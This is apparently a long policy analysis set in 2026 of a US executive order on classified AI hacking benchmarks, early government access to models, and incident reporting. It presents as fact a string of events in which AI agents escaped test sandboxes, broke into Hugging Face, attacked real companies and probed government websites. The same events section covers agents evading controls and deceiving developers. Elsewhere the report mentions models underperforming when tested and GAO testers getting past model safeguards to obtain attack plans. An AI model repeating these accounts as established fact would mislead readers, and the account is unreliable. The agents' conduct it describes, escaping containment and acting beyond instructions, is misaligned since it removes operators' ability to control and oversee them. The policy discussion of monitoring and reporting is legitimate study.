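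The NSA director then consults CISA, the National Cyber Director and the science adviser. They need some of the results to give useful advice, but the order doesn't specify how much they receive. CISA might receive the full scores or a one-page summary with the finding that Larch is unusually good at attacking industrial software. Commerce and the Treasury might learn only that Larch is now a covered model. CAISI could know Larch well if the developer had submitted it under its own agreement with CAISI, but CAISI's scores would come from different tests.

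The order lets the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that developers without security clearances might not learn how their own models scored. An engineer who knew only that Larch had crossed the threshold would not know which ability to restrict.

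From 30 January, the "Federal Government" has access to Larch. The order doesn't divide this access among agencies, so CISA might be able to use Larch to search civilian federal networks for flaws, or the NSA might be the only agency with a working copy. Mythos Preview reached the NSA roughly two months before CISA, and the order has no rule that would prevent a similar delay. On 1 March the 50 partners receive Larch and can test it on their own software. A hospital outside the group first gets access on 1 April, the same day that criminals can get it by opening an account.

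### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help a terrorist grow a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would not become a covered frontier model. A tendency to deceive users or escape human control would not count either. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making models act in line with human values, towards protecting AI and computer networks from attack.

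Deception could also distort the hacking scores. If a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, the NSA will underestimate its abilities. A benchmark that counts only successful attacks cannot distinguish a model that is unable to break in from one that did not try.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested some of the missing risks without telling the developers. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, GAO staff asked four popular models in spring 2026 for help with a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. All four resisted in some way at first, but the testers got around the safeguards, and each model provided a plan in under 12 hours. Outside experts confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. One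 scenario per model is too few to show much about how often the safeguards fail, but the test shows that a model can be dangerous without hacking anything itself.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and technology executives signed a separate, voluntary commitment with a wider scope, the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. The companies promised to monitor their models for biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking, to make sure the models don't break into systems in unintended ways, and to engage outside auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single test method. Each company therefore arranges its own checks on biological and chemical risks under the accord, while the government measures hacking ability with a single classified benchmark.

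### The ban on licensing

Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The legal publication Just Security argues that the President could not lawfully have created such a requirement through this order anyway, because he cited no statute that allows it. On this reading, section 3(c) mainly restates an existing legal limit.

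But the clause limits only section 3, so it does not stop the government from restricting a model under another law. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic removed both models from public access, possibly because an online service cannot easily check every user's nationality. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

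OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed on 26 June. The company said it had shown the government the model in advance and, at the government's request, was releasing it first to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release. These details come from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress.

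The launch of GPT-5.6 resembled the process in section 3, although the agencies had not finished designing that process. The government got access to the model first, then the partners, then the public. But officials held up the model for about two weeks between partner access and public release, a stage where the order gives the government no role. Summaries that mention only public release misread the order, even though that is the release officials delayed.

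Critics on the left and right concluded that the programme was voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation wrote on 26 June, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), that events had confirmed its prediction of a de facto preapproval regime. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic threatens every other developer, but concedes that the restriction may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

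The evidence for this view is good but limited. OpenAI said publicly that it had changed its launch because the government asked. No document shows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, and both cases came before the agencies finished the official framework. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described the government's approach in June as case-by-case intervention without clear rules, which a published framework could have supplied.

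### The August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final. An official said the agencies had finished it by the deadline and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The testing metrics were also secret (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could keep new American models from AISI, which publishes its results.

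The watchdog group Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued for it in a federal court in Washington on 1 September (Berg 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). It sued the offices of the National Cyber Director and the science adviser, the Treasury, and the Commerce bureau that handles export controls, but not the NSA.

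Two weeks later the government released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions: science adviser Michael Kratsios and chief technology officer Ethan Klein.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework itself, the terms for companies in the clearinghouse, the list of trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 matching records in full. The accompanying index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a report on a small website that links to the government's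 letter. Seven pages could hold a procedure and some terms of participation, but probably not a detailed set of tests.

The government cited three exemptions for this document. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret, and Exemption 5 covers privileged material such as internal deliberations. Citing Exemption 1 conflicts with earlier accounts. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, an Italian article on the lawsuit, says that the benchmark is classified but the framework is not. It also reports that a White House spokesperson, asked about this, said that unclassified material does not automatically go to everyone.

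Both could be true if a few lines of the framework are classified, such as a description of the threshold. Officials could also have classified the document after the request arrived, which the 2009 classification order permits under stricter conditions, including the direct involvement of a senior official. Exemption 5 looks harder to defend. The privilege for internal deliberations generally protects the drafts and advice that lead to a policy but not the adopted policy, and the White House had called this framework final. The government may be relying on another privilege, and a judge would have to decide.

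### Which companies have joined

The government has not named any company that has joined the framework. Some news reports list companies that signed other agreements. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as signatories of the September accord. Five developers have testing agreements with CAISI. Neither list shows which companies have agreed to let the NSA examine unreleased models.

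Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, gave the fullest public account on 27 August, when he told an event in Bethesda, Maryland, that the agency was talking to developers and wanted "access to all the models". *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) first reported the remarks. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, Kosiba did not name the companies, say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model, or indicate whether the early-access programme was fully running.

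He wanted much broader access than section 3 offers, which is early access only to models above the threshold. He also connected this access with getting new technology to NSA staff faster, so it might include ordinary subscriptions and models for the agency's own networks, as well as tests of unreleased products. A developer that agreed to one of these might reasonably want written confirmation that it had not agreed to the others.

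ExecutiveGov also reports that the White House told leading developers in August that it would exclude models with publicly available weights from the programme. A staged release makes less sense for these models, because any partner that receives the weights could pass them on. But early warning matters most for these models, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June. Even without the exclusion, the programme would be unlikely to cover Chinese open-weight models, because their developers would probably not volunteer them to the NSA.

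If the NSA director has designated a first covered frontier model, the decision has apparently not become public. The order does not require an announcement, so silence is weak evidence that the director has not designated one.

### The argument over secrecy

The strongest reason to classify the benchmark is the danger of publishing its tasks. If a task were built around an unreported flaw in a power company's software, publishing it would help attackers find the flaw. Hickok, who criticises the order, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Developers could also train a model on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, and inflate its score.

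A secret threshold also has some advantages. A developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. A public list of covered models would also help foreign intelligence services choose which models to target, although developers already advertise their most capable models.

These arguments support hiding the tasks more than hiding everything else. A tester can keep tasks private without classifying them. In July, for example, NIST announced an evaluation platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping tasks private is as effective as classifying them at keeping them out of training data, and staff do not need clearances to run the test. Classification is easier to justify for tasks that would expose a real flaw or an NSA method.

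AISI showed in December how much a tester can publish about a dangerous ability. It built a hardened practice network called Zero Energy, which imitated a company doing sensitive research, and told three OpenAI models to take control of the research section. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI also listed the test's weaknesses: the network had no human defenders, one of its Windows protections was switched off, and a mistake in a router's settings gave the models an easier starting position than intended.

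The router mistake is a good argument for outside scrutiny, because readers of AISI's report can take it into account when they judge the result. If the NSA made a similar mistake, only its own staff and the few officials it consults could notice, and a badly configured test might delay a developer.

Hickok objects mainly to the order's oversight provisions. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the GAO no role. Researchers cannot tell how the agencies set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. Congress can still ask for classified briefings, and the GAO ran its own tests independently of the order. But an official could treat a favoured company leniently with little risk of discovery.

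De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, proposes publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review while keeping the tests classified. Export rules have long worked this way. The government published the key length above which encryption software needed a licence, and kept its methods of assessment secret. She wants developers to be able to predict before training ends whether their models will face review. She would also have the government set a maximum review period, release the model automatically when it ends, give developers written reasons and a right to appeal, and publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed and for how long.

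A public threshold is easier to set for encryption than for hacking ability. Earlier US rules and proposals set a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in training, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, roughly a thirtieth of the US threshold and a third of the European one. De Mooy accepts that computing is only a rough screen, since further training after the main run can add abilities with little more computing. She would combine it with tests of what the model can do.

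The Federation of American Scientists proposes a more modest change that would leave the benchmark classified. It wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres have cleared staff and secure buildings, already work with the agencies in charge of the benchmark, and take no money from AI developers. They would assess the evaluation standards, while cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

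This would help catch technical errors like the one in AISI's router. It would offer less protection against political pressure, because the centres would be independent of the developers but not of the NSA's parent department, which would appoint them and already has contracts with them. The proposal to publish criteria for trusted partners seems easier to adopt, since a rule such as "operates a power grid serving more than a million people" reveals nothing about the benchmark.

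The Congressional Research Service raises problems that greater openness would not solve. The programme will have gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order provided no new money and left unclear what resources the agencies would have to build a benchmark. The government would also store sensitive details about the most capable models on its own systems, which would make those systems more attractive to hackers.

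### Acting on part of a result

A civilian agency can take general precautions knowing only that a model has been designated. If CISA learned only that Larch was covered, it could order federal agencies to install security updates within three days instead of fourteen. The Treasury could warn banks to expect more attacks after 1 April. Both would have to trust the NSA's judgement, but they would not need to know how Larch performed on each task.

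Choosing among precautions requires more detail than a yes-or-no designation provides. Such a designation would treat the two Astra models in AISI's test alike, because both succeeded in every completed run. But a typical success took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Defenders can rely on staff who check the alarms each morning if they expect an attack to take most of two days, but they need somebody watching overnight if they expect it to take 15 hours.

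The clearinghouse, which the administration launched in July as GOLD EAGLE, could share some of the missing detail. Its job is to confirm software flaws and work with companies to fix them. If Larch found an unknown flaw in a hospital's software during the NSA's tests, the clearinghouse could send out a fix without revealing the benchmark task or Larch's score. But section 3 does not require the NSA to tell the clearinghouse about flaws that models find during testing.

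The Commerce Department has the most direct power over a model, as its export controls in June showed. It imposed them before the classified benchmark was due, so it must have relied on other information. If Commerce restricted Larch because of a benchmark result, it would be using its legal powers based on a test that it did not run and perhaps could not read. The developer would ask Commerce what it had to fix before the model could go back on sale, and Commerce might need the NSA's permission to answer.

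## What the government learned of the 2026 AI agent break-ins

The early-access arrangement in the June 2026 order begins shortly before a developer releases a model. But the AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers that summer were still in training or testing, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the largest break-in. Intelligence officials would therefore have needed another way to learn of the danger in time.

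### The incidents and their dates

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, on a network that was supposed to keep AI agents off the internet. The agents got past the controls and inferred that the test's answers might be on Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, gained administrator-level control of one group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

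OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had instructed Claude to find hidden text on a fictional company's network and told it that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had left a connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude took login credentials from a real company and reached several hundred rows of its data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

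In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. One agent used login credentials it had found online to read public Census Bureau data, and others posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission on an online forum, according to New York Times reporting relayed in the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. Transluce, an outside AI research lab, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026).

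| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three organisations | US government websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | From April | Summer |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI and Transluce |
| When the developer knew | 20 July, after warning signs from May | 24 July | No exact date published |
| When a government learned | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | No date published | In the weeks before 25 September, from OpenAI |
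| When the public learned | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 30 July | 25 September |

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, but its staff had been seeing warning signs for almost eight weeks. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed that an agent had internet access it should not have had. An alert on 27 June led responders to the hacking tests, which they decided not to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of one of its internal systems. It made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical, reporting that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

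Outsiders cannot fully check this part of the story. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis concentrates on how the agents worked together. It does not cover the warnings in May and June, or the week after the break-in, when OpenAI worked out what had happened. For those dates, the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's own report.

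### What officials knew

The government first heard of the Hugging Face break-in from the victim. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company knew then that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites unnamed sources who told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' hacking only after the FBI had received a report. OpenAI's dates fit that account. Its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff linked it to the break-in the next day by comparing evidence with Hugging Face.

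It is less clear what OpenAI told officials, and when. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities. Neither OpenAI's (2026) first public statement, on 21 July, nor Anthropic's post of 30 July mentions a report to a government, though either company may have made one privately. A White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, had received a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The official did not say whether Kratsios knew anything before the public did.

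Members of Congress were still asking OpenAI for basic facts weeks later. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked OpenAI to release its logs and say when and how it first learned of the incident. OpenAI replied on 31 August without releasing the logs, and the office called the reply insufficient in a second letter. CyberScoop reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September and accused OpenAI of withholding important details from its August report.

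Governments were slow to learn of attacks even on their own websites. In June an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI told the Australian authorities on 10 September, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a security company executive, puts the delay at 84 days, which dates the intrusion to 18 June.

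The U.S. Education Department checked its systems and found no sign of any effect. The SEC said it was not aware of any access to nonpublic information. Both may well be right, because OpenAI describes most of the activity it had reviewed as routine reading of public pages, which a website's owner would have little reason to investigate. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might accidentally intrude on government systems.

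No public evidence shows that an intelligence agency noticed any of these incidents before a company did. The agencies could have secretly known more, but the law is a good reason to think they did not.

### Why the agencies may not simply look

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, sets the main rules for intelligence collection. It gives special protection to "United States persons", which include American citizens, permanent residents and companies incorporated in the United States. A US company loses this protection only if a foreign government directs and controls it, so the order protects OpenAI and Anthropic.

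Executive Order 12333 lets intelligence agencies collect information about a US person only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved, and only if the information falls into a listed category, such as public information, information the person agrees to hand over, or foreign intelligence. The order also forbids agencies other than the FBI to collect foreign intelligence inside the country in order to learn about the domestic activities of US persons. Those activities include a failed test on OpenAI's own servers, however dangerous the model.

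Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, the government normally needs a special court's approval to wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. It has to show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and an American developer whose software has misbehaved is neither. Section 702 of the act, which Congress has to renew periodically, allows surveillance without individual court orders, but only of foreigners outside the country. The NSA may not target a foreigner as a pretext for reading an American company's messages.

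The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes. In 1972 the Supreme Court rejected the government's claim that it could wiretap without a warrant to investigate purely domestic threats to national security, but left open the question of foreign powers. In 1978 it ruled that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter business premises if the owner refuses. Together, these rulings make it hard to argue that national security alone would entitle the NSA to enter a developer's network.

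A company's consent removes most of these obstacles. Executive Order 12333 would have allowed NSA specialists to read OpenAI's test logs in May if the company had invited them. Hugging Face could have asked the FBI to watch the intruder on its servers. The government's knowledge of the break-ins therefore depended mainly on whether companies recognised an incident and chose to report it.

If a foreign intelligence service had been running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the NSA could have targeted its officers abroad. The FBI could have sought a FISA order against anyone in the United States who was knowingly helping them to spy, including an OpenAI employee. In an emergency, the Attorney General can approve such surveillance immediately but must apply to the court within seven days. The targets would still have been the foreign service and its helpers, and an NSA report based on the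 intercepts would normally have replaced OpenAI's name with a phrase such as "a US company", unless readers needed the name to understand the intelligence.

The agencies need some evidence of a foreign connection before they can use most of these powers. For several days in July nobody had identified Hugging Face's attacker, so NSA analysts had a sound reason to search foreign messages they had already collected for clues to who was responsible. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July largely removed that reason. One foreign risk remained, because on 19 July agents had opened a path that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal research network to the internet. If foreign hackers had found that path, the NSA might have learned of the exposure from their messages. There is no public evidence that any hackers found it.

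The agencies may also use anything already public. Transluce, a small lab, found traces of agents' activity in data on the open web, including some aimed at the Justice Department and state governments, although it could not attribute all of it to OpenAI. Transluce had no warrant or access to OpenAI's logs, so even without new powers, the agencies could probably have seen more than they did.

### The channels that remain

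Developers can report incidents to the government even when no law requires it. In January 2025, CISA published a guide on how AI companies can share information about incidents. Law enforcement learned of the Hugging Face break-in quickly because the victim noticed and reported it. In Anthropic's case, the two affected organisations it was able to reach had noticed nothing, so they could not have reported it. OpenAI could have reported what its staff saw in May, but in early July its incident response leaders still had not understood the significance of the agents' communication.

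A company may also misjudge what is worth reporting. After a hacker broke into OpenAI in 2023, its executives did not tell the FBI, according to The Blaze, citing The New York Times. They assumed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. An intelligence agency would have been better placed to check that assumption.

**Testing agreements.** CAISI's agreements with both developers let it exchange information with them. Its testers might have caught a tendency to escape restrictions if they had given the same models long, difficult tasks. But the agreements don't let CAISI continuously monitor a company's own tests, and the main model in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research prototype. CAISI's existing work would probably have caught none of the incidents unless a developer had reported one under its agreement.

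A government customer can require prompt notice of security failures in its contracts. Defence contractors must already report cyber incidents that affect protected defence information, or the systems holding it, within 72 hours. OpenAI says the July incident did not affect customer data or its products, so a similar clause would probably not have applied. A contract could instead require a supplier to report any loss of control over an agent, including one in a research laboratory. That would have covered the July incident, but only if OpenAI had such a contract.

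**FBI investigations.** The FBI can interview witnesses, obtain records with a grand jury subpoena, and search a company's computers with a warrant. It could have opened a case based on Hugging Face's report before anyone knew who was responsible. However, the main federal hacking statute punishes intentional access, and it is unclear whose intention counts when an agent acts without instructions. The FBI would have had no obvious reason to open a case on Anthropic's incidents in April, because the victims had not complained.

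Information from an FBI case may not reach the people who test models. Grand jury evidence is secret even when it is unclassified. A prosecutor may share the parts that involve foreign intelligence with national security officials, but these incidents apparently involved none. CAISI's staff could generally see the evidence only if they were helping with the prosecution.

Congress passed a law in 2022 to require critical infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. The detailed rule was still awaiting White House approval on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), so companies did not yet have to report incidents under the law that summer. Even if the rule had been in force, it would mainly have required victims to report attacks on themselves. Hugging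 Face did so voluntarily, but Anthropic's victims had not noticed the attacks and so could not report them.

California law came closer to covering the developer. Since January 2026 the state has required frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. Most parts of the legal definition require death, injury or a catastrophe, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. Lawyers could disagree about whether OpenAI's agents met that test. If they did, a report would have been due by 4 August, counting from the July discovery, which was two weeks after the public announcement. Counting from the internal sighting on 26 May, it would have been due by 10 June, a month before the break-in.

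California may pass such reports to the federal government but does not have to. New York's law sets a shorter limit of 72 hours but was not due to take effect until January 2027. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that European rules may not have applied to the internal model.

### The October 2026 incident practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the AI Security Center and CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test AI agents. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI developed the practices with the AI Security Center and CISA, and that they carry out part of the July 2025 AI Action Plan. They followed a NIST workshop in May. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of NIST slides from that workshop, distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety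 knowledge from incident reporting, which means formally notifying a designated authority. The October practices encourage companies to report incidents but do not require it.

Their main subject is the "SI control incident" ("SI" stands for super intelligence). The agencies define this as one or more agents taking significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that undermine the operator's rules, controls or security measures. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. An event can be both a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, and a cybersecurity incident, which is an attack on a computer system. The break-in at Hugging Face was both.

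The ten practices, summarised from National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, are:

1. Build technical controls that limit what agents can reach.
2. Prepare staff and leaders to respond.
3. Monitor agents for unexpected activity.
4. Test the monitors and protect them from the agents.
5. Preserve and analyse evidence.
6. Contain or shut down unwanted activity.
7. Verify that containment works before restarting.
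8. Notify and work with affected parties.
9. Notify the government.
10. Share information with the public.

Several of these practices address decisions OpenAI made that summer. Under the sixth, an agent's activity should stop automatically after a control failure, but OpenAI's responders let the tests continue after the June alert. Under the seventh, a developer should confirm that its new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after it found the compromised system, and its repairs lasted about a day.

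Under the ninth practice, developers should first meet their existing legal duties, including reporting to CISA and law enforcement, and then voluntarily send information on control incidents and near-misses to both CAISI and the AI Security Center. They should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because a conventional cyber report might describe only the damaged system. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that the agencies want details made public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

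Sending the same report to both CAISI and the NSA avoids much of the difficulty with secrecy. A company's account of its test is normally unclassified, so CAISI would not need the NSA's permission to read it, and the two could discuss it from the start. The NSA could still classify its own analysis, for instance if it found that a foreign service had exploited the incident.

Near-miss reports could have given the most warning. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent that could not finish a task tried to get internet access and failed. Other agents succeeded on 26 May, and by then the company had something close to a full control incident. A report on 26 May would have reached CAISI and the NSA 46 days before agents began breaking into Hugging Face. But OpenAI would first have had to recognise the significance of what its staff had seen, and National Law Review's list gives no deadline for voluntary reports.

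The definition is also open to dispute. Anthropic regarded its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure to make the model behave as intended, because it had told Claude to break into a network and set no limits on where to look. A developer could claim that such an agent was following instructions, but the definition covers unstated limits as well as written ones, and Anthropic plainly did not intend Claude to attack real companies.

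The agencies also treat an agent's actions as instructed if an attacker caused them. If a foreign spy hijacked a developer's agent, the case would therefore not count as a control incident, although it would greatly interest the NSA. The developer should still report it to CISA or the FBI as an ordinary cyberattack. In the first hours a developer may not know whether an agent has been hijacked or is acting on its own, so it would be safer to report first and classify the event later.

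A TechRadar contributor whose company sells security services objects that the agencies wrote for AI developers and neglected the organisations that the agents attack. By his count, four developers disclosed about 30 unauthorised actions between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He wants potential victims to monitor agents through logs from the victims' own systems. The agencies do ask developers, in the eighth practice, to warn victims and share timelines with them, but his proposal is still useful because victims' logs don't depend on a developer's honesty or attention.

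Lawyers may also affect what companies share. National Law Review expects courts and customers to use the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which gives developers a reason to follow them. It also advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, so that the findings can stay confidential in court. OpenAI's outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, worked with its outside lawyers. A company worried about lawsuits might give the government a careful summary and withhold the records officials would need to check it.

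NIST planned further work on reporting, including new guidance and a community of organisations that handle AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The Super Intelligence Force, the task force under the DNI, was also to review incident reporting.

### Wider access or a civilian route

Supporters of wider intelligence access can point to the weeks OpenAI lost. NSA specialists who break into networks for a living might have recognised what the signs in May and June meant. An agency that received reports from every developer could also have noticed similar failures at several companies, a pattern no single company could see. When an attack's origin is unknown, the NSA can check for foreign involvement while the developer is still reading its logs.

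After the Hugging Face incident, a coalition of AI policy leaders called for a federal investigation that would use independent auditors and examine whether existing reporting mechanisms were adequate. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the coalition described the incident as the clearest possible warning shot. An investigation is a more modest proposal than giving the NSA a permanent view of developers' tests, because it would not require standing access to their networks.

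One civil-liberties objection to standing access is that developers store users' conversations about medical problems, legal disputes and political opinions. If the NSA could search those records for misbehaving agents, it could also read Americans' private messages without a warrant. This concern remains even if developers cooperate voluntarily. From 1945 to 1975, American telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams. Congress passed FISA three years after a Senate committee exposed the arrangement.

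Access to test logs alone would be less intrusive. The 2026 incidents happened during training and evaluation, when agents were mostly working on artificial tasks. A developer could also remove customer data before sharing the logs. A rule would still have to define "test log", since companies may use real conversations to train or test models.

Incident reports would also bring the NSA's two missions into conflict. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which the company reported to the maker. A detailed incident report could show the NSA's hackers how to exploit such a flaw before the maker had fixed it, so an AI developer might leave out the most important part. CISA is a safer recipient because its job is to get flaws fixed.

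Among the civilian agencies, CISA was short of staff, CAISI was short of money, and neither could trace foreign hackers as well as the NSA. The bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed in July would expand the Commerce Department's role, including by creating an official to oversee AI security and letting the department accredit outside auditors, but the department would need time and money to build the necessary expertise.

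The summer's break-ins make a stronger case for mandatory reporting to a civilian agency than for wider collection by the NSA. In every case the developers already had the evidence, and the delays occurred because they did not recognise it or did not tell anyone. CISA could receive the first report, share it with CAISI, and call in the NSA if it saw signs of a foreign power or a threat to national security systems. The law would need to set a short deadline for that referral and limit how the NSA could use any software flaws it received. It would also need to cover near-misses in research laboratories, because a duty to report only harm to outsiders would not have required OpenAI to report its failed controls in early July.

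## The intelligence director as head of domestic AI policy

On 4 October 2026, after the summer's break-ins, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), in charge of coordinating the government's AI policy. Clayton chairs a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after the administration's new name for AI. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition regulator; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and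 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

All four leaders trained as lawyers, according to the biographies in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Clayton also has an engineering degree, and he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term before becoming a federal prosecutor in New York. Kupor helped build the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They know how to regulate, prosecute and finance companies, but they will need others to tell them what an AI model can do.

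The Force has 120 days to examine AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what part the federal government should play in regulating it, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article on a conservative news site. Counted from the announcement, the time runs out on 1 February 2027. At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force reportedly adopted a charter and asked the President's council of science advisers to study three areas of risk:

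- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses
- control of AI models, and accountability for what they do

This mandate covers more than the June order's classified benchmark, which measures only hacking ability. The third area includes the kind of failure that led to the summer's break-ins.

The Force's budget, staff and formal powers are not public, and no one has publicly promised to publish its report. A president cannot give a task force the power to fine companies or license models unless a statute allows it, but the Force's leaders keep the powers of their own offices. Ferguson's commission can investigate a company for deceiving its customers, and Clayton can tell the intelligence agencies what to collect abroad.

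### What the law says about the director's job

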